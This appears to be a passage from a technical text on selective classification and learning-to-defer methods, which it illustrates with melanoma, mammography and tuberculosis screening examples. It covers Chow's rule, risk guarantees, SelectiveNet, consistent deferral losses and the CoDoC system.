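Reviewers who have to check every prediction often have too little time for any of them. A model that abstains can reduce their work, but its designer has to decide which predictions to withhold. The oldest methods for choosing them use no information about the person who will handle the withheld cases. These methods go back to C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition in the 1950s and, according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), worked out the best trade-off between errors and abstentions in 1970.

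### Chow's rule

Chow's rule puts a price on abstaining. Let a wrong label have a loss of 1, a right label a loss of 0 and an abstention a loss of *R*. If *p_k(x)* is the probability that image *x* belongs to class *k*, then giving the label *k* has an expected loss of 1 − *p_k(x)*. The best label is the most probable one, and its expected loss is 1 minus the highest class probability. Abstaining has a loss of *R* whatever the image. Answering is therefore at least as good as abstaining exactly when

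$$1 - \max_k p_k(x) \le R \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \max_k p_k(x) \ge 1 - R$$

If *R* is 0.2, five abstentions are as bad as one error. The model should answer only when its highest class probability is at least 0.80, the threshold used in the melanoma example so far.

| Image | Probability of melanoma | Best label | Expected loss of answering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mole on the back | 0.05 | Benign | 0.05 | Answer |
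| Black lesion on the shoulder | 0.88 | Melanoma | 0.12 | Answer |
| Mole on the calf | 0.22 | Benign | 0.22 | Abstain |
| Mole on the forearm | 0.35 | Benign | 0.35 | Abstain |

The model abstains on the calf mole even though "benign" would probably be right, because the expected loss from that prediction, 0.22, is slightly higher than the penalty for abstaining.

With two classes, abstention is pointless if *R* is one half or more. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the higher one is at least 0.5 and the expected loss of answering is at most 0.5. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) notes that with *k* classes the highest probability can be as low as 1/*k*. The limit on *R* therefore rises to 1 − 1/*k*, which is about 0.86 for a model that sorts lesions into seven types.

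The limit also changes if the two errors have different losses. Suppose again that a missed melanoma has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If *p* is the probability of melanoma, "benign" has an expected loss of 10*p* and "melanoma" has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. With *R* at 0.2, the model should abstain when both expected losses are above 0.2, which happens when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.80. The flat mole on the back now goes to the dermatologist, because calling it benign has an expected loss of 0.5. Abstaining can be worthwhile as long as *R* is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

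Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, handle rare classes differently. Their method withholds predictions for all cases with scores between two cutoffs. It chooses the cutoffs to raise the probability that, among the cases the model answers, a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

Chow assumed that the class probabilities were known exactly. In practice, designers use a model's estimates instead, an approach that Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, trace to work by Herbei and Wegkamp in 2006. Much of what goes wrong with abstention comes from the difference between these estimates and the true probabilities.

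### Setting a target instead of a cost

Many organisations would struggle to choose a value for *R*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, where choosing *R* means deciding how bad a handover is relative to a crash. It is often easier to set a target for coverage or for *selective risk*, the error rate on the cases the model answers.

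If dermatologists have time for only 300 of every 1,000 images, the clinic needs coverage of at least 70% and wants the lowest selective risk it can get. Writing *φ* for coverage, *ρ* for selective risk and *c* for the required coverage, the problem is to choose the classifier *f* and the gate *r* that solve

$$\min_{f,\,r}\; \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi \ge c$$

The clinic could instead cap the selective risk and ask for the highest coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes both options for a bank that scores loan applications. The bank would set the coverage if it had a fixed number of staff. If it needed to keep errors low, it would cap the risk and use the resulting coverage to estimate how much human work to plan for.

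These problems are closely related to Chow's. With a cost of *R* per abstention, the average loss per case is

$$\phi\,\rho + R\,(1-\phi)$$

The second term is fixed at any given coverage, so the lowest selective risk gives the lowest average loss. In the running example, a threshold of 0.80 gives coverage of 70% and a selective risk of 5%. The average loss is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.095, compared with 0.12 if the model answers everything. A clinic could reach this threshold by setting *R* to 0.2, requiring coverage of 70%, or capping the selective risk at 5%. *AbstainGNN* (2026) credits Franc and Průša with analysing this equivalence in general.

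The choice between a fixed penalty for abstaining and a fixed coverage matters more when the mix of cases changes. If a clinic starts to see harder images, a model with a fixed penalty will send more of them to the dermatologists. If the clinic instead keeps adjusting the threshold to hold coverage at 70%, it will limit the dermatologists' workload, but the model will make more errors.

### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

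To reach a target coverage, a designer can take the following steps:

1. Train the classifier on one set of images and keep a second set out of training.
2. Run the classifier on the held-out images and record each confidence score.
3. Sort the scores. For coverage of 70%, set the threshold at the score that 30% of the images fall below.
4. Measure coverage and selective risk on a third set of images.

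The third step doesn't require diagnoses, so a clinic can use recent images that nobody has labelled yet. But a designer who sets a target for selective risk needs the diagnoses to count errors.

The held-out set is necessary because networks tend to be more confident on images they were trained on. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, show how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When they set a threshold on the training images to get coverage of 70%, coverage on new images was only 60%. With *n* held-out images, the coverage will be within the following distance of the target with probability 1 − *δ*:

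$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a probability of 95%, this is about 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 images and 1.4 points with 10,000. Pugnana and colleagues found few large misses when they set thresholds this way on 44 datasets.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

A target for selective risk is harder to hit. If the model answers 700 held-out images and gets 35 wrong, the observed selective risk is 5%, but the true rate is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn that, for this reason, a threshold chosen to match the target on held-out data can miss it on new data.

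Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 paper proposes a method called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR). The user chooses a target risk and a small probability *δ* of failure. SGR searches for the lowest threshold at which a pessimistic estimate of the selective risk is below the target.

The pessimistic estimate comes from the binomial distribution. Suppose the model answers *n* of the *m* held-out images at some threshold and gets *e* of them wrong. SGR finds the error rate *b* that solves

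$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *e* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. When this probability is tiny, the true rate is very unlikely to be higher than *b*. SGR tries about log₂ *m* thresholds and divides *δ* among them, because the estimate for each one could be wrong.

The table shows how the search runs for a clinic with 1,000 held-out images, a target of 5% and a *δ* of 0.001. The error counts are invented but consistent with the running example.

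| Step | Images answered | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound *b* | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 4.8% | Lower the threshold |
| 2 | 750 | 45 | 6.0% | 9.9% | Raise the threshold |
| 3 | 625 | 22 | 3.5% | 7.1% | Raise the threshold |

Each step halves the remaining range, and after ten steps the model answers only slightly more than 500 images. At the old threshold of 0.80, with 700 images answered and 35 errors, the bound would have been 8.8%. The guarantee therefore reduces this clinic's coverage by almost 20 percentage points. More held-out data or a less strict *δ* would make the reduction smaller.

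Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR with a *δ* of 0.001 on three collections of photographs, using about 5,000 held-out images for each CIFAR collection and 25,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Target risk | Risk on new images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 5% | 4.1% | 45% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5% | 4.7% | 49% |

The guarantee covers only the average over all answered images, so the error rate may be much higher for some groups of patients. It also assumes that future images come from the same source as the held-out ones. SGR always returns a threshold, even when none of those it tried has a bound below the target. With 1,000 held-out images and a *δ* of 0.001, a clinic could guarantee a risk of 1% only if the model answered at least 917 of them without error.

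This last limit probably explains a poor result in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. At that target, the worst method's error rate averaged about three times the target, and the best method's about a third of it. Anyone who uses SGR should check the bound it returns as well as the threshold.

### Ambiguous cases and novel cases

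The confidence score used so far, the highest class probability, reflects only some kinds of uncertainty. Ruggieri and Pugnana separate ambiguous cases from novel ones. An *ambiguous* case lies near the boundary between classes. The forearm mole is ambiguous because 35 of every 100 moles that look like it are melanomas, and training on more images of such moles would not change that. A *novel* case is unlike the training data. A tattoo is novel to a model trained only on moles and melanomas, and a child's skin is novel to a model trained on adults. More training data of the right kind would help with novel cases.

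The highest class probability is low for ambiguous cases, but it can be very high for novel ones. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it was built for, so it can't assign any probability to "neither". For example, a simple model might use darkness and asymmetry to separate melanomas from benign moles with a straight line, with its confidence growing with distance from the line. A jagged black tattoo is darker and less symmetrical than anything in the training data, so it falls far from the line on the melanoma side, and the model might give it a melanoma probability of 0.99.

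A score based on distance from the training images has the opposite weakness. It flags the tattoo, which is far from all of them, but does not flag the forearm mole, which is close to many.

| Score | What it measures | Ambiguous cases | Novel cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | How probable the best label is | Catches them | Often misses them |
| Gap between the top two classes | How far the best label is ahead | Catches them | Often misses them |
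| Spread of an ensemble's predictions | How unsure several separately trained networks are | Catches them | Catches some |
| Distance to training images | How close the nearest known cases are | Misses them | Catches them if the distance is meaningful |
| Estimated density | How common such inputs are in the training data | Misses them | Catches them if the estimate is good |

Pugnana and colleagues tested an extreme case of novelty by giving models images made of random pixels. A model that abstains well would withhold every prediction, but no method did so on all 20 image datasets. The best method, which measured the uncertainty of an ensemble of ten networks, still made predictions for 22% of the random images on average. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods made predictions for nearly all the random images.

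But novelty scores may add little when the new data resemble the old. Jürgens and colleagues compared many scores for a model that identifies molecules from their mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Scores meant to capture the model's lack of knowledge did not improve the choice of which predictions to withhold. The probability of the top candidate took little computation and worked well, and a measure of the total uncertainty about the candidates worked best overall. Measures of uncertainty about the molecule's individual features were useful only when the aim was to predict those features correctly, and did not reliably show whether the model had found the right molecule.

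A clinic can check each image for novelty and ambiguity, and withhold the prediction if either check flags the image. It then has to set both thresholds within the dermatologists' available time, because every unusual but easy image that the novelty check withholds leaves less time for the ambiguous ones. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite only a few attempts to combine the two checks in a principled way.

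### Adding a rejector or training one jointly

All the methods above add a threshold to a trained classifier. The alternative is to train the classifier and the rejector together. This can help only because real models have limited capacity and get the class probabilities wrong. If the probabilities were exactly right, Chow's rule would already be the best possible.

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv compare a model that can abstain to a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies all ten. They credit Cortes and colleagues (2016) with first proposing to train the predictor together with the rejector, which decides when to abstain. The rejector has its own parameters, so it doesn't have to rely on the predictor's confidence score. That could help when a straight-line classifier's errors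 cluster in a corner far from the line, where its confidence is high.

SelectiveNet is a single network with three outputs. One gives the label and another gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the model answers. The third also gives a label, but the designer uses it only during training. The training loss, with the settings that Geifman and El-Yaniv chose, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\hat\rho + 32\,\max(0,\; c - \hat\phi)^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat\ell_{\text{all}}$$

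Here *ρ̂* is the average loss on the training images, weighted towards those the model would answer, and *φ̂* is the coverage. If coverage falls below the target *c*, the squared term adds a penalty. The last term is the loss of the third output on all the training images. Without it, the network would concentrate on an easy subset before it had learned to extract useful features.

On CIFAR-10, this gave lower error rates than a threshold on the highest class probability of an ordinary network.

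| Coverage | Threshold on an ordinary network | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

These relative gains are sizeable, but they did not hold up well in broader tests. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on their 44 datasets and found that between 8 and 14 of them, depending on the coverage and the type of task, were statistically indistinguishable from the best. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best at least once. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks, with a threshold on their average top probability, always ranked first. A single ordinary network did about as well as the ensemble on two-class tasks and slightly worse on the others.

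The comparison may be a little unfair to SelectiveNet. It needs separate training for each target coverage, and the researchers saved computing time by tuning its settings for only three of the seven targets. Even so, a method that needs this much tuning is less attractive to a clinic than one that works with the clinic's existing classifier.

When joint training does help, the gains may come from a stronger classifier rather than from better decisions about when to abstain. Feng and colleagues observed this in 2023, according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), which reports much the same for language models. If the gains do come from the classifier, a designer can keep it, discard the learned rejector and put a threshold on the class probabilities. The evidence favours starting with the most accurate classifier available and a simple threshold,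 and adding an ensemble if the clinic has the resources to train and run one.

### Miscalibrated scores and bad rankings

A clinic needs well-calibrated scores if it applies Chow's threshold directly, but not if it sets the threshold on held-out data, because it then uses the scores only to rank the images.

Moving the threshold isn't enough if the model ranks its predictions poorly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares models with an ideal ranking, which puts every right prediction ahead of every wrong one. The melanoma model is right on 880 of 1,000 images, so with an ideal ranking it could answer 700 of them without an error. With its actual ranking, it makes 35 errors on the 700 it answers, so its accuracy is 5 percentage points below the ideal. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the images alone don't show which of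 the moles like the one on the forearm are melanomas.

Good calibration doesn't imply a good ranking. Suppose a model gives 200 images the same score of 0.85 and is right on 95 of the 100 taken with one camera and 75 of the 100 taken with another. The score is perfectly calibrated on average, but no threshold on it can separate the two sets of images.

Most methods for fixing calibration stretch or compress the scores and leave their order largely unchanged. The most common one, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration but barely narrowed the gap. Averaging the predictions of five networks narrowed the gap the most, because averaging changes the order of the images.

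### Data shift

Rankings get worse when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detection model on images from a different hospital system, and an object classifier on an existing set of artificially corrupted photographs. Both models fell further short of the ideal, and the object classifier's shortfall grew with the severity of the corruption. Such models become confidently wrong, so a threshold set on the old data lets more errors through, and a guarantee from SGR no longer applies.

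A clinic may not notice that a model is making more errors on images from a new camera. If the model stays confident, its coverage looks normal even as its error rate rises, whereas a drop in confidence would reduce coverage and probably lead somebody to ask why. The surest way to detect the problem is to have dermatologists read a random sample of the images that the model answers. In a sample of 200 images, a selective risk of 5% would produce about 10 errors and a risk of 15% about 30, a large enough difference to see. Reading the sample takes up some of the time that abstention was supposed to save.

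### When people find the same cases hard

Even on familiar data, a well-calibrated model can withhold the wrong cases if the person who takes them does no better than the model. Rabanser and Papernot found that models did worse on the photographs that human labellers disagreed about most, which suggests that people and models often struggle with the same images. Those photographs showed everyday objects, so the overlap may be larger or smaller for dermatologists looking at moles.

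Chow's rule can't account for this, because *R* is the same for every image. If a dermatologist's time were free, an *R* of 0.2 would be right for a dermatologist who misdiagnoses 20% of the withheld images, or 60 of the 300 in the running example. If the dermatologist misdiagnoses 90 instead, *R* should be 0.3, and a model that uses 0.2 abstains too often.

The problem is likely to be worst for ambiguous images. A dermatologist who sees only the photograph of the forearm mole faces the same overlap between benign moles and melanomas as the model does. Abstaining helps if the dermatologist can learn more, for instance by asking whether the mole has grown or taking a biopsy. A person may need only a glance to judge a novel image, such as the tattoo, but the usual confidence scores are most likely to miss these images. To send people the cases where they do better than the model, a designer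 has to replace the constant *R* with an estimate of how often the person is wrong on each kind of image.

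## Models that hand cases to a human expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. In one of their examples, a model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so it abstains whenever a lesion might be one. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

### The deferral loss and the best rule

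For a single case, the loss that Madras and colleagues use is, in the notation of the melanoma example,

$$L_{\text{defer}} = (1-r(x))\,L(f(x),y) + r(x)\,\big[L(h(x,z),y) + \gamma\big]$$

This is the system loss introduced earlier, plus a penalty *γ* for each deferral. The gate *r(x)* is again 1 when the system defers. If the dermatologist's loss were the same on every image, the term in square brackets would be a constant, like Chow's *R*. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to reject is this special case of learning to defer.

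With the 0-1 loss, the best rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let *p_M(x)* be the model's chance of being right about image *x*, which is its highest class probability, and let *p_H(x)* be the dermatologist's chance of being right about images like *x*. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − *p_M(x)*, and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − *p_H(x)* + *γ*. Deferring is better when its expected loss is lower, which means when

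$$p_H(x) - \gamma > p_M(x)$$

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) state this rule for *γ* = 0 in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* and prove that no other rule has a lower error rate. Two kinds of image show how this rule differs from Chow's.

| | Model right | Dermatologist right | Best rule, *γ* = 0 | Chow's rule, *R* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 60% | 55% | Model answers | Model abstains |
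| Image B | 85% | 95% | System defers | Model answers |

Chow's rule makes the wrong choice for both kinds of image. On 100 images of each kind, it leads to 45 errors by the dermatologist and 15 by the model, or 60 in total. The best rule leads to 40 errors by the model and 5 by the dermatologist, or 45 in total. The dermatologist reads 100 images under either rule, so the whole gain comes from which images the dermatologist reads. If eight readings counted as much as one error, *γ* would be 0.125. The model would then keep image B too, because 0.95 − 0.125 is less than 0.85.

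The gate can make use of information that only the dermatologist has. It has no data on whether a particular mole has grown, but past records may show that dermatologists who ask about growth are right on 85 of 100 moles like the one on the forearm, while the model is right on 65.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on real data about defendants and patients, but simulated the human decision-maker with a second classifier that saw extra information. In one test, they flipped 30% of this simulated expert's predictions for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer sent the expert a larger share of the older defendants, for whom the expert was reliable. Its best versions were more accurate than either the model or the expert alone, and at every rate of deferral it did better than a system with a constant penalty for deferring.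 But errors that depend on age are easy to learn, and a real doctor's mistakes may be much harder to predict.

### A loss that training can use

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A deferral loss that counts errors gives no such direction, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change any label or decision to defer, so the loss stays the same.

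Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no gate with a probability of deferring, and the error count with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Mozannar and Sontag extended this approach to more than two classes, with the log loss for the model and the 0-1 loss for the expert. They proved that combining these losses can lead to the wrong decisions, because they are on different scales. On images of type A, a calibrated model is wrong 40% of the time and has an average log loss of 0.67. The dermatologist is wrong 45% of the time, which gives an average 0-1 loss of 0.45. Training would therefore favour deferring, although the dermatologist makes more errors.

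In their experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs, by contrast, the system learned never to defer to the expert, because the network fitted its training images so closely that its log loss approached zero while the expert's loss stayed the same.

Mozannar and Sontag's own solution treats deferral as one more class. A network for *K* labels gets *K* + 1 outputs, and a function called softmax turns them into positive shares *q* that add up to 1. The system takes whichever action has the largest share. If *y* is the true label, *m* is the expert's answer and ⊥ stands for deferral, the loss for one image is

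$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log q_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for training classifiers, and it rewards a large share for the true label. The second term rewards a large share for deferral, but only on images that the expert got right. On those images, the network has to trade one share off against the other, because the shares have to add up to 1. If the expert was wrong, the network can lower its loss only by raising the true label's share.

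Over many images that look alike, the average loss is lowest when each share is proportional to how often its action is right:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{1+p_H}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{p_H}{1+p_H}$$

| | Model's best label | Other label | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.60 / 1.55 = 0.39 | 0.40 / 1.55 = 0.26 | 0.55 / 1.55 = 0.35 | Model answers |
| Image B | 0.85 / 1.95 = 0.44 | 0.15 / 1.95 = 0.08 | 0.95 / 1.95 = 0.49 | System defers |

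Dividing by 1 + *p_H* doesn't change the order of the actions, so the decisions match the best rule. This makes the surrogate loss *consistent*, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, gives decisions that also minimise the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag's loss was the first consistent one for more than two classes, according to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026).

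### Better estimates of the expert's accuracy

A consistent loss can give the right decisions without giving useful probabilities. A clinic may want to know how likely the dermatologist is to be right, for instance to change *γ* without retraining the network. The formulas above give *p_H* = *q*_⊥ / (1 − *q*_⊥). With perfect training, *q*_⊥ is never more than one half, but a real network may output 0.6. The estimate is then 1.5, which can't be a probability.

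In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) replace the single set of shares with separate yes-or-no classifiers. A system for seven types of lesion would have one classifier for each type and an eighth that estimates whether the dermatologist will be right. Each gives a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers don't have to add up to 1. They prove that the loss used to train these classifiers is also consistent.

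One drawback is that the seven estimates for the lesion types no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do badly when data are scarce or some classes are very rare. That could matter in skin cancer clinics, where few referrals turn out to be cancer. Montreuil and colleagues describe a compromise, published by Cao and colleagues in 2024, that keeps the estimate for the expert between 0 and 1 without splitting the classes into separate yes-or-no questions.

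### Underfitting when deferral has a cost

Adding *γ* to the training loss causes another problem, which Mozannar and Sontag's general formula makes visible. If *c_i* is the cost of action *i* and *c*_max is the cost of the worst action, their loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K+1} (c_{\max} - c_i)\,\log q_i$$

The training therefore rewards each action by the amount it saves compared with the worst action. The table shows the rewards for a system that distinguishes seven types of lesion, when *γ* is 0.1 and the dermatologist is wrong about the image.

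| Action | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 0 | 1.1 |
| Each of the six wrong labels | 1 | 0.1 |
| Defer | 1.1 | 0 |

Deferring is now the worst action, so every wrong label gets a small reward for being slightly better than deferring. The six wrong labels together get 0.6, compared with 1.1 for the right one. With 1,000 classes, the wrong labels together would get 99.9. The loss is still consistent, because the right label has the largest individual reward, but the differences between labels become so faint that a network with limited data may not learn them. The classifier then does worse than an ordinary one trained on the same images, which is called *underfitting*.

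Montreuil and colleagues credit Narasimhan and colleagues (2022) with first identifying underfitting in systems that defer to one expert. Narasimhan's team proposed correcting it after training, and in 2024 Liu and colleagues proposed changing the training itself. A simpler option for a clinic with well-calibrated estimates is to leave *γ* out of the training and subtract it from the dermatologist's estimated accuracy when the system decides whether to defer.

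### Guarantees for limited models

Consistency concerns the best of all possible functions, but a designer has to choose from a limited class, such as networks of a certain size, which may not contain the best function. Mozannar and Sontag therefore define a second property, now usually called *realizable H-consistency*, where *H* is the class of models. If a surrogate has this property, and some classifier and gate in the class together make no errors, then a designer who comes close enough to minimising the surrogate within the class also gets close to zero errors.

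For several years, no loss was both consistent and realizable H-consistent. The mixed log and 0-1 loss is realizable H-consistent for common hypothesis classes but isn't consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point out in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that the cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses are consistent but not realizable H-consistent. The same team presented losses with both properties for a single expert in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), and the 2025 paper extends such guarantees to several experts.

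Montreuil and colleagues analyse the simplest loss in the 2025 family. For one expert, it is

$$1 - \big(q_y + \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,q_\perp\big)$$

The loss equals the probability that the system would make an error if it chose its action at random according to the shares. It is thus a smooth version of the original error count, which helps explain why it leads to good decisions. However, it depends only on the total share of the acceptable actions. If the dermatologist was right, giving the whole share to deferral gives the same loss as giving it all to the true label. When the loss is at its minimum, the best action has the whole share, so the shares no longer show how likely the model or the dermatologist is to be right.

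The 2026 paper by Montreuil and colleagues separates the two estimates. One part of the network outputs ordinary class probabilities, and another outputs the expert's chance of being right. When the loss is at its minimum, both outputs equal the true probabilities. The separation also removes a side effect of the 2020 loss, which gives an image the expert got right twice the influence on training of one the expert got wrong. On a dataset of clothing images, the new loss did better than the 2020 loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

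These results leave open what happens when every available model makes errors. For example, the realizable guarantee never strictly applies to melanoma diagnosis from images alone, because some benign moles and melanomas look the same. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists this among the open problems and notes that even consistent losses can give suboptimal systems in such cases. Some papers, including the two by Mao and colleagues, also use H-consistency bounds, which limit how far the system can fall short of the best in its class, given how far the surrogate loss is from its minimum after training.

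### Joint and staged training

*Joint training* adjusts the classifier and the deferral rule together. In *staged training*, the designer trains or buys a classifier, then fits a deferral rule to it without changing the classifier.

The argument for joint training is that a classifier with limited capacity shouldn't use that capacity on cases the expert will take. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only separate classes with a straight line. The expert classifies one group perfectly. Training the classifier on all the cases fits one line to both groups, and that line may not separate the classes in either. Joint training can fit the line to the group that the expert doesn't handle.

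In 200 random versions of a similar problem, their joint method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a staged one (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). But this gain required a setting that made the classifier ignore the cases the expert got right, and their proof of consistency doesn't cover that setting. With the original loss, the joint method matched the staged one.

The gains were smaller with more flexible models. In the CIFAR-10 test, a simulated expert labelled some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Joint training was about 1 point better on average than the staged method. The advantage grew to almost 8 points with only 2,000 training images, partly because the staged method had to train two separate networks on them. On tweets that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, the two methods were about equally accurate.

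In another test, with an expert simulated from real people's labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, joint training gave 96.3% accuracy and staged training 95.1%. The joint system deferred to the expert on 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the staged system. Per 1,000 images, it avoided 12 errors but required 278 more expert readings, or about 23 for each error avoided, which a clinic might not accept.

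In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) give the example of online fraud detection, where analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases with the help of the model's score. A specialised classifier, trained jointly, may be useless on those purchases because it never had to learn them. It also can't take over the analysts' cases if they are temporarily unavailable. In the melanoma example, if the dermatologist were ill, an ordinary classifier would mislabel 85 of the 300 hardest images, and a specialised one might do much worse.

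Joint training also needs an expert's answer for every training image, which clinics rarely have. Staged training can work with fewer answers, because the deferral rule is usually much simpler than the classifier. But its guarantees are weaker in one respect, because they hold only relative to systems that use the same fixed classifier.

We think staged training is the better default for a clinic. Joint training helps most when the model or dataset is small, and few clinics can retrain a commercial classifier. The newest joint losses are also closer to staged training than earlier ones were. If a designer trains two separate networks with the loss that Montreuil and colleagues propose, one learns the diagnosis and the other learns when the expert is right. This is very similar to the staged method that Mozannar and Sontag used for comparison in 2020.

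### CoDoC, a staged system

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a staged system for medical images. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google or DeepMind, describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. They designed it for diagnostic models that can't be changed, because regulators approved them in a fixed form or the manufacturer keeps the details secret.

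CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the model's score for the disease, from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It never uses the image. For every score, it estimates whether deferring would improve a weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the diagnostic model calls a mammogram positive if the score is at least *θ*. For a score *z* below *θ*, the gain from deferring is, in simplified notation,

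$$A(z) = \lambda\,f_1(z)\,u(z) \;-\; (1-\lambda)\,f_0(z)\,v(z)$$

Here *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the shares of all cancers and of all healthy women with that score. The clinician catches a share *u* of those cancers and wrongly recalls a share *v* of those healthy women for more tests. The weight *λ* sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. Above *θ*, deferring can instead prevent false alarms at the risk of missing cancers. CoDoC defers wherever the gain is positive, which is usually a middle range of scores.

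For example, a range of scores just below *θ* might contain 4% of all cancers and 1% of all healthy women. If the clinician catches half of those cancers and recalls 10% of those healthy women, deferring every case in the range raises sensitivity by 2 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.1 points.

A simpler method tries many ranges and keeps the one that did best on past cases. With few cancers in the data, many ranges do equally well, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small American one.

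The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each mammogram there, and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the model's scores with the opinions that past readers had recorded.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
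| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The most impressive result is in the last row, where CoDoC was slightly better than double reading on both measures and reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20% fewer.

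Some of the other gains involve a trade-off. Paired with the first reader and tuned for sensitivity, CoDoC would catch about 32 more of the 414 cancers than the model alone, but it would also recall about 530 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than the model's because their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points. About 17 needless recalls for each extra cancer caught may well be worthwhile, but a screening programme would have to decide.

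On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of five commercial models, with no significant loss of sensitivity, but it brought no significant gain for the two strongest. To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted much more flexible deferral rules directly to the test data, which overstates the possible gain. Even so, they found almost none. A clinic can run the same check on its own records before adopting such a system.

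The tests were all retrospective, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The readers formed their opinions during ordinary screening, and they may read differently when a system chooses their cases.

CoDoC also treats all images with the same score alike, even if the clinician is good at reading some of them and bad at others. Madras and colleagues found that a rule based only on the model's output couldn't adapt to a simulated expert who was unreliable for younger defendants. In the English data, CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the reader had better specificity than the model, but only because the scores happened to reflect the difference. It made up much of the model's shortfall for these women but didn't outperform the reader.

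*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* builds on the approach with a system for judging the severity of liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. The combined system reduced the number of cases that radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

### Errors in the deferral rule

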